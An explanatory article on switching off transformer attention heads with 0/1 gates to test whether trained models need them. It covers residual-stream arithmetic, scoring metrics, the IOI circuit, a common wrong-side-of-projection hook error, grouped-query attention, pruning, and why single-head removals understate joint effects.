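# Masking attention heads with 0/1 gates to test whether a trained network needs them

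## Attention heads, the residual stream and what an ablation asks

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and carry information from one word of the text to another. To find out whether a trained transformer needs a particular head, a researcher can switch it off and measure how the output changes. This is usually done with a gate, a number that multiplies the head's output and is set to 1 to keep the head on or 0 to turn it off. Engineers use such tests to find heads they can delete to make a model smaller and faster. Interpretability researchers, who study how a network arrives at its answers, use them to find the heads involved in a given behaviour. The test takes only a few lines of code, but interpreting the result is harder and requires some knowledge of how a transformer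 is built.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use heavily). The model then keeps one running vector at each token position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe every layer as reading from the stream, computing something and adding the result back. Because layers only add to the stream, a component can erase what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative.

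Each layer consists of attention followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Only the attention heads move information between positions, so anything the model computes about a name early in a sentence must pass through them to reach the last word.

At position $i$, a head works as follows. Three learned matrices turn residual stream vectors into shorter vectors: a query $q_i$ for the position itself, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for every position $j$ it may look at. In GPT-style models those are the current and earlier positions; in BERT, an older type of model that reads a whole sentence at once, they include later ones too. The head takes the dot product of its query with each key and divides by the square root of the vectors' length $d_h$. It then applies the softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers adding up to 1. These numbers are the attention weights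 $A_{ij}$, and the head uses them to form a weighted sum of the values:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Queries and keys settle where the head reads, values settle what it picks up there, and the two are separate.

The layer then joins the results of its heads end to end into one long vector and multiplies that by a matrix $W_O$, the output projection, which maps it into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting $W_O$ into one block per head gives exactly the same answer:

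$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ \vdots\\ r^{H}\end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

Each attention head adds its own term to a sum, so removing one head leaves the other terms in that layer unchanged. Later layers can still be affected, because they take the altered residual stream as input.

After attention, the MLP processes each position separately. It applies a matrix, a non-linear function and a second matrix, then adds the result to the stream, as attention does. Current models also normalise the stream before attention and before the MLP. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift, while Llama 2 and some other models skip the subtraction and only rescale. Removing a head's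 output from the sum usually changes the size of the vector, and so the number it is divided by, which means that all the other terms are scaled slightly up or down when they reach the next component.

The unembedding matrix then converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into a probability for each possible next token.

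### Scoring the output

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself and researchers use other scores:

- The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. It is 0 for complete certainty and negative otherwise, and its unit is the nat.
- The loss of a language model is the average log-probability of the tokens that really came next, with the sign flipped. Lower is better.
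- Accuracy is the share of examples on which the model's answer is right. It moves only when an answer flips.
- The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. A difference of 3.56 makes the right answer about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.
- BLEU, a score for machine translation, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

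Some studies instead use the KL divergence, which compares the model's entire output distribution before and after a change and does not depend on which answer is correct.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared several of these metrics on the same experiments and recommended the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that push against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a reason based on the architecture. Every component adds to the residual stream, so, ignoring normalisation, each one adds some amount to the logit difference. Anything that raises both candidates' logits equally cancels out.

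### The IOI task

Much of the evidence about heads in language models comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A simple rule solves the task: collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Because the answer is a single token with one obvious rival, the logit difference between the two names is a suitable measure of performance. An experimenter can also replace the names with three unrelated ones, which keeps the grammar the same but leaves no right answer.

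GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found that the logit for Mary exceeded the logit for John by 3.56 on average and was higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, probably because it counts an answer as correct only when the right name beats every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name. The 2022 measurements are consistent with this, since the right name received an average probability of just 49%.

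Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, a subset of the model's components that together carry it out. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads, pass this information to the last position and steer attention away from John. The name mover heads then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. Few behaviours of any language model have been mapped in such detail, although GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards and the task is narrow. Researchers still try out new methods on this task because they can check the results against the circuit.

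### Looking at a head and removing it

Before researchers intervened on attention heads, they mostly inspected attention maps, which plot the weights $A_{ij}$ as a grid. Many of these maps look meaningful. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how the maps showed heads linking verbs to their objects or pronouns to the people they stood for, and how readers came to treat these patterns as explanations. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could yield the same predictions, which made it hard to keep treating the patterns as explanations.

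In the equations above, an attention weight sets a value vector's share of the mixture but does not reflect how large that vector is. Ferrando and colleagues list this as a known flaw of relying on weights alone. A head may put nearly all its weight on one token whose value vector is close to zero, and so add almost nothing to the residual stream. For this reason, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) uses value vectors and head outputs as well as attention weights to judge whether a head is inactive.

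The effect of a head's output depends on its direction as much as its size. The IOI circuit contains a few negative name mover heads, which attend to names just as the name mover heads do but write in the opposite direction, lowering the logit of the name they attend to. The two kinds look alike on an attention map. Even a large output in a sensible direction makes no difference if no later component uses it.

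An ablation tests that dependence directly. The experimenter runs the trained model on a dataset and records its score, runs it again with the head's output replaced by a value that lacks its normal information, and takes the difference. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write it as

$$\Delta = P(\text{model with the head ablated}) - P(\text{intact model})$$

where $P$ is the chosen metric, and they spell out two conditions. The ablated model may differ from the original only in the value of the component under test, and the replacement value should reveal nothing about the current input. Zero, which is what a closed gate supplies, meets the second condition. So do several other replacements, and they can give quite different results.

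An ablation holds the weights and the input text fixed, but the activations of later layers change because those layers run again on the altered stream. The measured result includes their response, so researchers call it the head's total effect. The head's direct effect is what it adds to the output without passing through later components. The result can also depend on the dataset. The 2025 study of inactive heads describes an experiment in which Guo and colleagues zeroed individual heads of Llama-2-7B and found that the change in loss could differ between text from Wikipedia and text from GitHub.

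### Ablating a model and retraining it

Machine-learning papers also use the word "ablation" for a different experiment. Researchers who propose a new design often include an "ablation study", in which they leave out one part, train the reduced model from scratch and compare it with the full one. The remaining parts can learn to compensate during training, so this experiment tests whether a model of that design needs the part to learn the task. Ablating a part of an already trained model instead tests whether that model's particular weights rely on it.

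Whether a finished model needs a head and whether the model needed that head during training are separate questions, and their answers can differ in either direction. A finished model may fail without a head even though a model trained without it would have learned to do the same work elsewhere. A head may also be dispensable after training but useful during it. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from finished models without retraining, and they report tentative evidence that the benefit of having many heads comes partly from training. They call a head that can be removed with little loss of performance "redundant given the rest of the model", which means redundant relative to that model's other components. The word "ablation" doesn't show which question a study addresses, since they also use it for their test-time removals.

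### Needed, sufficient, and what a head computes

A head is needed for a behaviour if removing it impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the other heads. Removing a head tests only whether it is needed, and Kadem and Zheng list the failure to test sufficiency among the method's limits. To test sufficiency, an experimenter starts from a run in which the behaviour is broken, restores the head's normal output and checks whether the behaviour returns.

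Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that a component can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. In the first, component C produces the answer only if A and B both work. Breaking A ruins the answer, so A is necessary. Repairing A in a run where everything is broken does not restore the answer, because B is still broken, so A is not sufficient. In the second, C needs only one of the two. Repairing either one restores the answer, but breaking A alone has no effect, so a researcher who removes components one at a time will conclude that neither A nor B matters. Real transformers contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head resembles the first circuit, and redundant heads resemble the second.

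Whether a component is sufficient depends on what the experimenter leaves in place. A late component's normal output already reflects the earlier components it reads from, so restoring that output can make the late component look sufficient even when several earlier ones are indispensable. The same is true of a whole circuit. When Wang and colleagues switched off the heads outside their circuit by setting them to an average output, rather than zero, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. This is good evidence that the circuit's heads suffice when all the MLP layers are still running.

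An ablation can show that a network needs a head without showing what the head computes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined this problem in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of right answers to clock-time sums by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's normal output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. A simple classifier could also read task information from the selected heads. By the usual standards, the leading head appears to carry a signal for the model to add.

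Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the head carried the instruction to add, the model should have moved towards the sum. The log-probability of the sum rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the copied output came from a prompt with the same operation as the target. The head was passing on general information about the prompt. Quirke ran the full version of this test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and leaves open the possibility that an untested component carries the operation. The ablation correctly showed that the model needed this head, but it didn't show what the head was needed for.

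## How a 0/1 gate switches off one attention head

An attention layer's output is a sum with one term per head, so a gate only has to multiply one of those terms. Michel and colleagues put a mask variable in front of each term and allowed it two values, 0 and 1. Many models also add a fixed vector, the output bias $b_O$, after the output projection. With that included, the gated layer writes

$$a_i = b_O + \sum_{h=1}^{H} g_h\, W_O^{h}\, r_i^{h}$$

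into the residual stream at position $i$. Here $r_i^h$ is head $h$'s weighted sum of values, $W_O^h$ is its block of the output projection and $g_h$ is its gate. With every gate at 1 this is the original layer. Setting $g_3$ to 0 removes the third term. The gates are no part of the trained model; an experimenter adds them afterwards.

A layer with two heads and a residual stream of only two numbers is enough to show the arithmetic. Let each head's result be a single number, 2 for head 1 and 1 for head 2. Head 1's block of $W_O$ is the vector (1, 0.5) and head 2's is (−1, 1); in GPT-2's code these would be the two rows of the matrix. The layer writes

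$$2 \cdot (1,\, 0.5) + 1 \cdot (-1,\, 1) = (2,\, 1) + (-1,\, 1) = (1,\, 2).$$

Closing gate 1 leaves (−1, 1), which is what head 2 writes by itself. Closing gate 2 leaves (2, 1).

### A forward pass with one gate closed

Suppose an experimenter sets the gate of one head to 0 in the fifth layer of a 12-layer model. The first four layers run as before, so every head in the fifth layer receives its usual input, and the other heads produce their usual outputs. The switched-off head still computes its queries, keys and attention weights, but its result is multiplied by 0, so it adds nothing to the residual stream. Its attention map can therefore still be plotted, and the run is no faster than a normal one. The layer adds the other heads' contributions and the bias to the residual stream, which still carries everything added earlier.

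Every later component then runs on the altered stream, so a head in layer 9 may attend to a different word because a head in layer 5 is off. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) compares this method with a variant that reuses the attention weights from a run with no heads switched off, so that only the later values can change. It reports similar results for both.

Normalisation also rescales the terms that remain. Suppose the stream is (3, 1) before the two-head layer. With both gates open, the layer turns it into (4, 3), which has length 5. With gate 1 closed, the stream becomes (2, 2), which has length about 2.8. If the next component first divides its input by that length, closing the gate makes the original (3, 1) contribute about 1.8 times as strongly, although nobody intervened on it. In a real model, a single head usually affects the length far less.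 According to the developers' notes for the interpretability library TransformerLens, headed *further comments*, one can mostly treat the scale as a constant, except when the components under study make up a good fraction of the stream.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) shows how much the later layers matter. The experiment used two kinds of switch on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks. One scales only a component's direct effect and leaves the stream intact for the later layers. The other, a gate, alters the stream itself. The model had to pick the right definition of a medical term out of five. The direct effect of a head in layer 17 was enough to pick the right option 75.5% of the time, and that of a head in the last layer 74.4%. Closing the first head's gate lowered the model's accuracy by 6.49 percentage points, while closing the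 second's lowered it by 0.20. Fourteen layers come after the first head and only one MLP after the second, which may explain part of the gap.

### Biases

All heads in a layer share the output bias, so it stays when one head's gate closes. *CASS* (2026), a method for merging fine-tuned models, likewise excludes the output bias from its head masks, though the masks do cover each head's own query, key and value biases.

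The value bias is less straightforward. In GPT-2 each head adds a fixed vector $b_V$ to all its value vectors. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the weighted sum contains that vector exactly once, wherever the head attends:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(v_j + b_V) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j + b_V$$

The TransformerLens notes conclude that a head's value bias is a constant of the layer, not of the head. In the library's older model format, the loading code moves this bias into the layer's output bias, $b_O$. This changes the model's output only when the head is ablated. In the original GPT-2, a closed gate removes the constant along with everything else the head writes, whereas in the converted version the constant stays. Two researchers can therefore correctly zero-ablate the same head of GPT-2 small and get slightly different numbers because their software arranges the weights differently.

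### Where to put the zero

Multiplying a head's result by 0 and multiplying its block of $W_O$ by 0 come to the same thing:

$$W_O^h\,(0 \cdot r_i^h) = (0 \cdot W_O^h)\, r_i^h = 0$$

Closing a head's gate is equivalent to deleting the output projection weights that multiply the head's result. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) uses this equivalence for current decoder models, treating a zeroed head result as a pruned input of the output projection. The gate works just as well at several other points in the calculation, but not at every point that looks suitable.

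| What the experimenter sets to zero | What the head then adds to the residual stream |
|---|---|
| Its value vectors, bias included | Nothing |
| Its attention weights, after the softmax | Nothing |
| Its result $r^h$, before the output projection | Nothing |
| Its block of $W_O$ | Nothing |
| Its queries, keys or raw attention scores | An equal-weight average of the values, passed through $W_O^h$ |
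| A head-sized slice of the layer's output, after the projection | Its usual output with some coordinates missing, like every other head |

The fifth row follows from the softmax, which turns equal scores into equal weights. A head with zeroed queries therefore attends equally to every position available to it, and still adds its output to the residual stream. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ablates heads this way, so its results do not measure the effect of closing a gate.

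A gated layer can also rescale the heads that stay on. In *Layer-wise Pruning of Transformer Attention Heads for Efficient Language Modeling* (2021), the layer multiplies the remaining terms by $H$ divided by the number of open gates. With 12 heads and one gate closed, the other 11 terms each grow by about 9%. This is reasonable when the model keeps training with its gates in place, as this one does. In a test of a finished model, it would mix the effect of removing one head with the effect of amplifying all the others.

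### The wrong side of the output projection

The last row of the table shows an easy mistake, which is to zero an output channel instead of a head. In the two-head layer, zeroing the first channel (the first of the two numbers the layer outputs) turns (1, 2) into (0, 2). This removes neither head, since removing head 1 should give (−1, 1) and removing head 2 should give (2, 1). It deletes the first coordinate of both heads' outputs and keeps the second.

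Researchers usually insert gates with hooks, small functions that run when the model reaches a chosen point and can replace the numbers there. Hugging Face's Transformers library once had a built-in option for masking heads, which worked only with its plain "eager" implementation of attention. According to the release notes for version 5 (*pypi transformers 5.0.0*), from January 2026, both head masking and head pruning were removed, so anyone using the current version has to write the hook. The most obvious place to attach it is the output of the whole attention module, but that output has already passed through $W_O$.

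In GPT-2 small, applying the gate on the wrong side of the output projection doesn't cause an error. The 12 heads each produce 64 numbers, or 768 when joined, and the projection's output also has 768 numbers, so the code can zero a slice of 64 on either side. Editing the weights directly carries a similar risk. The Transformers library stores each head's block of the output projection as a set of rows in GPT-2 and as a set of columns in Llama. Both matrices are square, so zeroing along the wrong axis doesn't cause an error either.

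Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in an existing codebase and measured its consequences. The test used GPT-2 small on a copying task, in which the model is given four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. Huang switched off each of the 144 heads in turn, once with the wrong hook and once with a hook on the projection's input, and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.057, and the five most important heads by the wrong method and the five by the right method had no heads in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap in the top five.

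The wrong hook's top five heads included none of the correct top five. Two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would have no top-five head in common about 84% of the time, so the wrong hook did about as well as picking heads at random. Its results differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.067 nats per head, while correctly ablating a randomly drawn head lowered the log-probability by only about 0.03 nats on average.

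Elhage and colleagues observed that, leaving normalisation aside, one could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it accordingly, and have a model that behaves exactly as before. The seventh block of 64 coordinates therefore has no special connection with the seventh head, so the two methods should be unrelated. Such a rotation would change what the wrong hook deletes but not the result of a correct gate.

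Huang documents the error in one codebase and tests it on two closely related models, so we don't know how many published results it affects. When the code is public, a reader can often check whether it zeroes the head before the output projection, as it should.

### Tests that catch the error

Huang's code runs three checks on a small GPT-2 configuration before any experiment starts:

1. The correct hook sets exactly the requested head's slice of the projection's input to zero and leaves every other channel as it was.
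2. Once the hook is gone, the model's output returns exactly to its original value.
3. The wrong hook changes the logits but leaves the projection's input untouched.

The third check shows that the wrong hook also changes the output, so a changed output isn't enough to confirm that an ablation is correct. Nor is it enough to check that the vectors removed one at a time add up to the layer's full output. In the two-head layer, closing each gate in turn removes (2, 1) and (−1, 1), which add up to the full output of (1, 2). Zeroing each output channel in turn removes (1, 0) and (0, 2), which also add up to (1, 2).

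A better test uses the equivalence with zeroed weights. The experimenter copies the model, sets the head's block of $W_O$ to zero in the copy, and compares the copy's logits with those of the hooked original. They should agree apart from rounding. The experimenter can also check that a layer with all its gates open reproduces the original output, which rules out a stray scaling factor, and that a layer with all its gates closed still adds the bias $b_O$, which the wrong hook would erase.

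Libraries made for this kind of work remove some of the risk. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* shows how to ablate a head with a two-line function attached at `hook_z`, a point before the output projection where the heads are still separate. The line `activation[:, :, 3, :] = 0` switches off the fourth head in the layer, since the third index selects the head and counting starts from zero. According to the manual, hooks added outside the library's temporary context stay in place until the user removes them. A forgotten hook therefore leaves a gate closed in the next run, which the researcher may mistake for a run of the intact model. Huang's second check guards against this mistake.

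### Which token positions

The colon in the second place of that line selects every token position. Keng and Sun also apply their gates at every position, and so does the formula at the start of this section, because $g_h$ has no position index. An experimenter can also add a position index, $g_{h,i}$, and close the gate at only some positions.

The positions at which a gate is closed affect what the test can find. The IOI heads that detect the repeated name do so at the second "John". Closing one of them only at the last position would leave its output at the second "John" unchanged, so the head would appear not to matter. Closing it at every position avoids this problem but also removes whatever else the head does in the sentence, so a drop in performance no longer shows where the head's output was needed. In a GPT-style model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions,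 so a gate closed at one position can affect only that position and later ones.

During text generation, a model saves time by storing the keys and values of the tokens it has already processed. If the gate closes only after the model has read the prompt, later layers still use stored keys and values from the intact run, so the result mixes the intact and gated models. For an ordinary ablation, the gate has to close from the first token. Fast inference software can make this difficult. *Logit-Contribution Scoring* had to replace the generation loop of vLLM, a popular inference engine, because the standard loop gives no access to individual heads. The replacement handles only one request at a time.

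### Gates on MLP blocks

The same kind of gate can switch off an MLP block, the other half of a transformer layer. Keng and Sun multiply the block's whole output by a gate, so the block adds nothing at that layer when the gate is 0.

An MLP's output is also a sum, with one term for each of its hidden activations (the numbers between its two matrices), so finer gates are possible. In *Structured Pruning of BERT-based Question Answering Models*, McCarley, Chakravarti and Sil (2019) give each activation its own gate, which makes 3,072 MLP gates per layer in BERT-base, compared with 12 head gates. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) assigns one gate to each contiguous group of activations and applies it after the non-linear function.

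The performance drop from closing an MLP block's gate is hard to compare with the drop from closing an attention head's gate. In BERT-base, one MLP block has 24 times as many weights as one head, so a larger drop from closing the MLP gate may only reflect that more weights were switched off.

### Heads that share keys and values

So far each head has had its own queries, keys and values. Many current models instead use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. This reduces the memory needed during generation. *QK-Wanda* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key/value heads in each layer, so four query heads share each set.

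A gate on the result of one query head still removes only that head. The other three continue to use the shared keys and values, and each head has its own attention weights and its own block of $W_O$. *Logit-Contribution Scoring* notes that heads in one group can therefore contribute differently to the logits, even though they share value vectors. Closing a head's gate is still equivalent to zeroing its block of $W_O$.

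The first row of the table no longer holds, because zeroing a value vector now switches off all four heads that use it. *QK-Wanda* makes the same distinction for single weights, where deleting a query weight alters one head but deleting a key weight alters every head that shares the key.

Pruning methods handle shared key/value heads differently. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes a key/value head together with the whole group of query heads that share it. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) removes query heads one at a time and zeroes the shared weights only after the last query head in the group is gone. In a paper on such a model, removing one "head" may therefore mean removing one query head or a whole group of four, and removing the group is a much larger intervention.

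### Masking a head and pruning it

A closed gate leaves the model at its full size. To save memory or time, an engineer has to delete the head's query, key, value and output weights and build smaller matrices from the remaining weights. If nothing else changes, the pruned model computes the same function as the masked one. McCarley and colleagues first settle the gate values, then discard the gates and cut the matrices down. Removing 44% of the heads from one BERT-large model cut its running time on a question-answering test by 16% and its size by 13%. The savings are much smaller than the share of heads removed because attention is only part of the network.

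The savings from removing heads also depend on how the model is used. When Michel and colleagues physically removed half of BERT's heads, the model processed 17.5% more examples per second in batches of 16 or 64, but less than 3% more in batches of one or four. Deleting a single head saves even less with grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values. In Llama 3.1-8B, each group of four query heads has ten equally sized blocks of weights: four for queries, four for output, one for keys and one for values. Removing one query head frees two of the ten, its query and output blocks, and the model must still store the shared keys and values for the other three heads.

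What researchers do after deleting a head matters more for testing whether the network needed it. McCarley and colleagues trained most of their models further after pruning. *Exceeding Structural Pruning for Diffusion Transformers without Training* (2026), which shrinks image-generating transformers, does no further training but recovers part of the lost output from the remaining features. Both are sensible ways to get a good small model, but after either adjustment, or after retraining from scratch, a small loss is no evidence that the original network could do without the missing heads.

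## Removing one head, or all but one, from a trained model

The simplest experiment with gates is to close one, score the model, reopen the gate and move on to the next. Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 with two trained models. The first is a large transformer that translates English into French. Its encoder processes the English sentence and its decoder generates the French one. It has three kinds of attention: self-attention in the encoder, self-attention in the decoder, and encoder-decoder attention, through which the decoder uses information from the English sentence. Each kind has 6 layers of 16 heads, for a total of 288 heads. The second is BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

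### One gate at a time

The intact translation model scored 36.05 BLEU on newstest2013, a set of news sentences. Michel and colleagues list the effect of removing each of the 96 encoder self-attention heads on its own. The most harmful removal lowered the score by 0.53 BLEU, and the most helpful raised it by 0.24. They tested each change by resampling the test sentences 1,000 times and called it significant if p was below 0.01. Only 8 of the 96 changes were significant, and in half of those the translations improved without the head. At that threshold, 96 tests would produce about one false positive even if no head mattered. Removing most of BERT's heads one at a time also made little difference to its accuracy.

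Removing a head raised the score in 71 of the 96 cases, mostly by a tenth of a BLEU point or less. These gains are not independent evidence that removal helps, because all 96 comparisons use the same intact run on one test set. If the intact model happened to do slightly badly on those sentences, nearly every removal would look like a slight improvement.

Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019, *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*) applied the same 0/1 gate to the heads of a model that summarises news articles. Some heads attended in recognisable patterns, such as to place names or to the neighbouring word. Except for a head trained specifically to copy words from the article, removing any single head did not significantly change ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. The paper concludes that heads, even those with an interpretable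 pattern, "do not affect model performance", but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that removing any one head, other than the copying head, does not significantly affect this score while the rest are active.

### All but one head in a layer

Michel and colleagues then kept only one head in a single layer, left the other layers unchanged, and repeated the test for each head. In 15 of the translation model's 18 attention layers, keeping only the best head left the score within 0.4 BLEU of the original. In the other three, the score fell by 1.31 BLEU for the first encoder layer, 1.55 for the fifth encoder-decoder layer, and 13.56, more than a third of the original score, for the last encoder-decoder layer. This last layer is where the decoder attends to the English sentence for the final time, which may be why one head is not enough there.

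In BERT, reducing any one layer to a single head caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. This is stronger evidence of redundancy than the single removals because 11 heads were masked at once. It still needs some caution, since even layer 9's drop of 0.96 percentage points was not statistically significant.

Each remaining head was the best of 12 or 16 candidates, chosen on the same data used to score it, so luck may have inflated these figures. Michel and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the head chosen on separate data. For translation, they chose the head on newstest2013 and scored it on newstest2014.

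| Translation layer reduced to one head | Change in BLEU, head picked on the test data | Change in BLEU, head picked on separate data |
|---|---|---|
| First encoder self-attention layer | −1.31 | −1.96 |
| Fifth encoder-decoder layer | −1.55 | −2.75 |
| Last encoder-decoder layer | −13.56 | −18.89 |

On separate data, only half of the translation model's layers could be reduced to one head without a significant change in performance, while BERT's result held in all 12 layers. The paper describes these findings as similar to the earlier ones. That is fair for BERT but generous for the translation model, since the earlier finding was that most of its layers need only one head.

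Both versions of the test also leave every other layer intact. In a 2020 article about the work, Michel and colleagues note that removing heads from the whole model at once may compound the damage, and conclude that "in general, multiple heads are better than one".

### The same heads on a second dataset

A head that looks dispensable on one set of news sentences might matter on other text, so Michel and colleagues repeated the single removals on a second dataset for each model. They tested the translation model on MTNT, a collection of Reddit comments, and BERT on the "mismatched" part of MultiNLI, which draws on kinds of text missing from its training set. In both models, the effects of removing each head correlated above 0.5 between the two datasets, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same.

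The small changes in the first experiment were not pure noise, because they correlated with the changes on different text. But a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, so a head's effect on one dataset only roughly predicts its effect on the other. Both datasets in each pair also test the same task, so a head that matters only for some other task could look useless on both.

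### "Redundant given the rest of the model"

Michel and colleagues infer that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification matters because they closed one encoder gate at a time, leaving the other 95 open. Each result applies to one head, and the "rest of the model" includes the other heads they found redundant, so the results don't show that all these heads can be removed together.

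Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits, where a component needs either or both of two others, can be put into numbers with two heads. Suppose a task scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the two gates. The score might depend on them in several ways:

- either head suffices: $\max(g_1, g_2)$
- their contributions add up: $(g_1 + g_2)/2$
- the task needs both: $g_1 g_2$
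- the task uses neither: always 1

The costs for all four settings of the gates are then as follows.

| Gates ($g_1$, $g_2$) | Either suffices | They add up | Both needed | Neither used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing heads one at a time produces only the two middle rows. In those rows, a pair in which either head suffices looks the same as a pair the task never uses, so a head may still be used even if removing it does not reduce performance.

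Adding the performance drops from removing each head alone also does not reliably predict the drop from removing both. The sum is correct if the heads' contributions are additive. If either head suffices, the sum is 0 but the true drop is 1, and if the task needs both, the sum is 2 but the true drop is still 1. The joint effect has to be measured by removing both heads, as in the bottom row, and a model with many heads has too many combinations to test them all. BERT-base has 144 heads, which gives 10,296 pairs and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ gate settings.

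In the 2019 translation results, the effects of removing single heads do not add up to the effect of removing many at once. The 96 single-head changes sum to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU, which would imply that the model translates best with no encoder attention. The first encoder layer can be checked directly, because the test that kept only one head used the same model and sentences. Depending on which head is kept, the single-head changes for the other 15 sum to between −0.51 and +0.13 BLEU, but the measured change from removing all 15 together was −1.31 at best.

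### Where the interaction comes from

The outputs of the heads in a layer add up in the residual stream, but the effects of removing them need not, because the attention and MLPs of the following layers and the scoring itself are non-linear. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and each of two heads adds 4 to the logit difference in favour of the right one. With both heads on, the difference is 8 and the right word gets 99.97% of the probability. With one off it gets 98.2%, and with both off, 50%. Removing either head alone therefore lowers the probability by about 1.8 percentage points, while removing both lowers it by about 50. The logit difference falls by 4 for each single removal and by 8 for the joint removal, so the effects do add up when measured in logits.

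Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when either of two causes would be enough to produce it. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that causes in a neural network often add up instead, so each has a measurable effect. Mueller also notes that nobody had yet shown a clear case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how models that take both images and text respond when an image conflicts with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, closing the gates of 21 heads together often flipped the model's answer. In 85.5% of the flipped examples, removing any one of these heads alone did not flip the answer. Single removals still lowered the margin of the remembered answer by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so counting only changed answers would have missed these contributions. In PaliGemma 3B, no single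 removal was enough in 35.3% of the flipped examples, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect, so the amount of redundancy varies considerably between models.

On the IOI task, the problem remains even with a better metric. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eleven heads of GPT-2 small, the name movers and their backup heads, which matter more once other heads are removed. The effects of removing each head alone add up to a 0.67 drop in the logit margin. Removing all eleven together lowers the margin by 1.30, about half of its intact value of 2.57. For a random set of the same size, the individual effects added up to roughly the joint effect. Adding up single removals therefore often works for arbitrary heads but underestimates the joint effect of heads that do the same job, which researchers are most likely to study together.

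Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, found all three kinds of interaction in the same model. They studied connections between components instead of whole heads, and sorted them into OR gates (either suffices), AND gates (both are needed) and ADDER gates (the effects add up). These are logic gates, unrelated to the 0/1 gates on heads. Removing one connection from an OR gate barely changed the output. Removing one from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing two from an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one. These results partly follow from the sorting method, which also relied on interventions. A more informative finding is that, on the IOI task, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates typically joined heads with different functions.

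Kadem and Zheng conclude that if the effect of removing head A depends on whether head B is present, importance is not a property of A alone. Many methods still assume that heads contribute independently because this makes the search practical. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) state that they treat the effect of removing several heads as roughly the sum of the separate effects, and everything else as noise.

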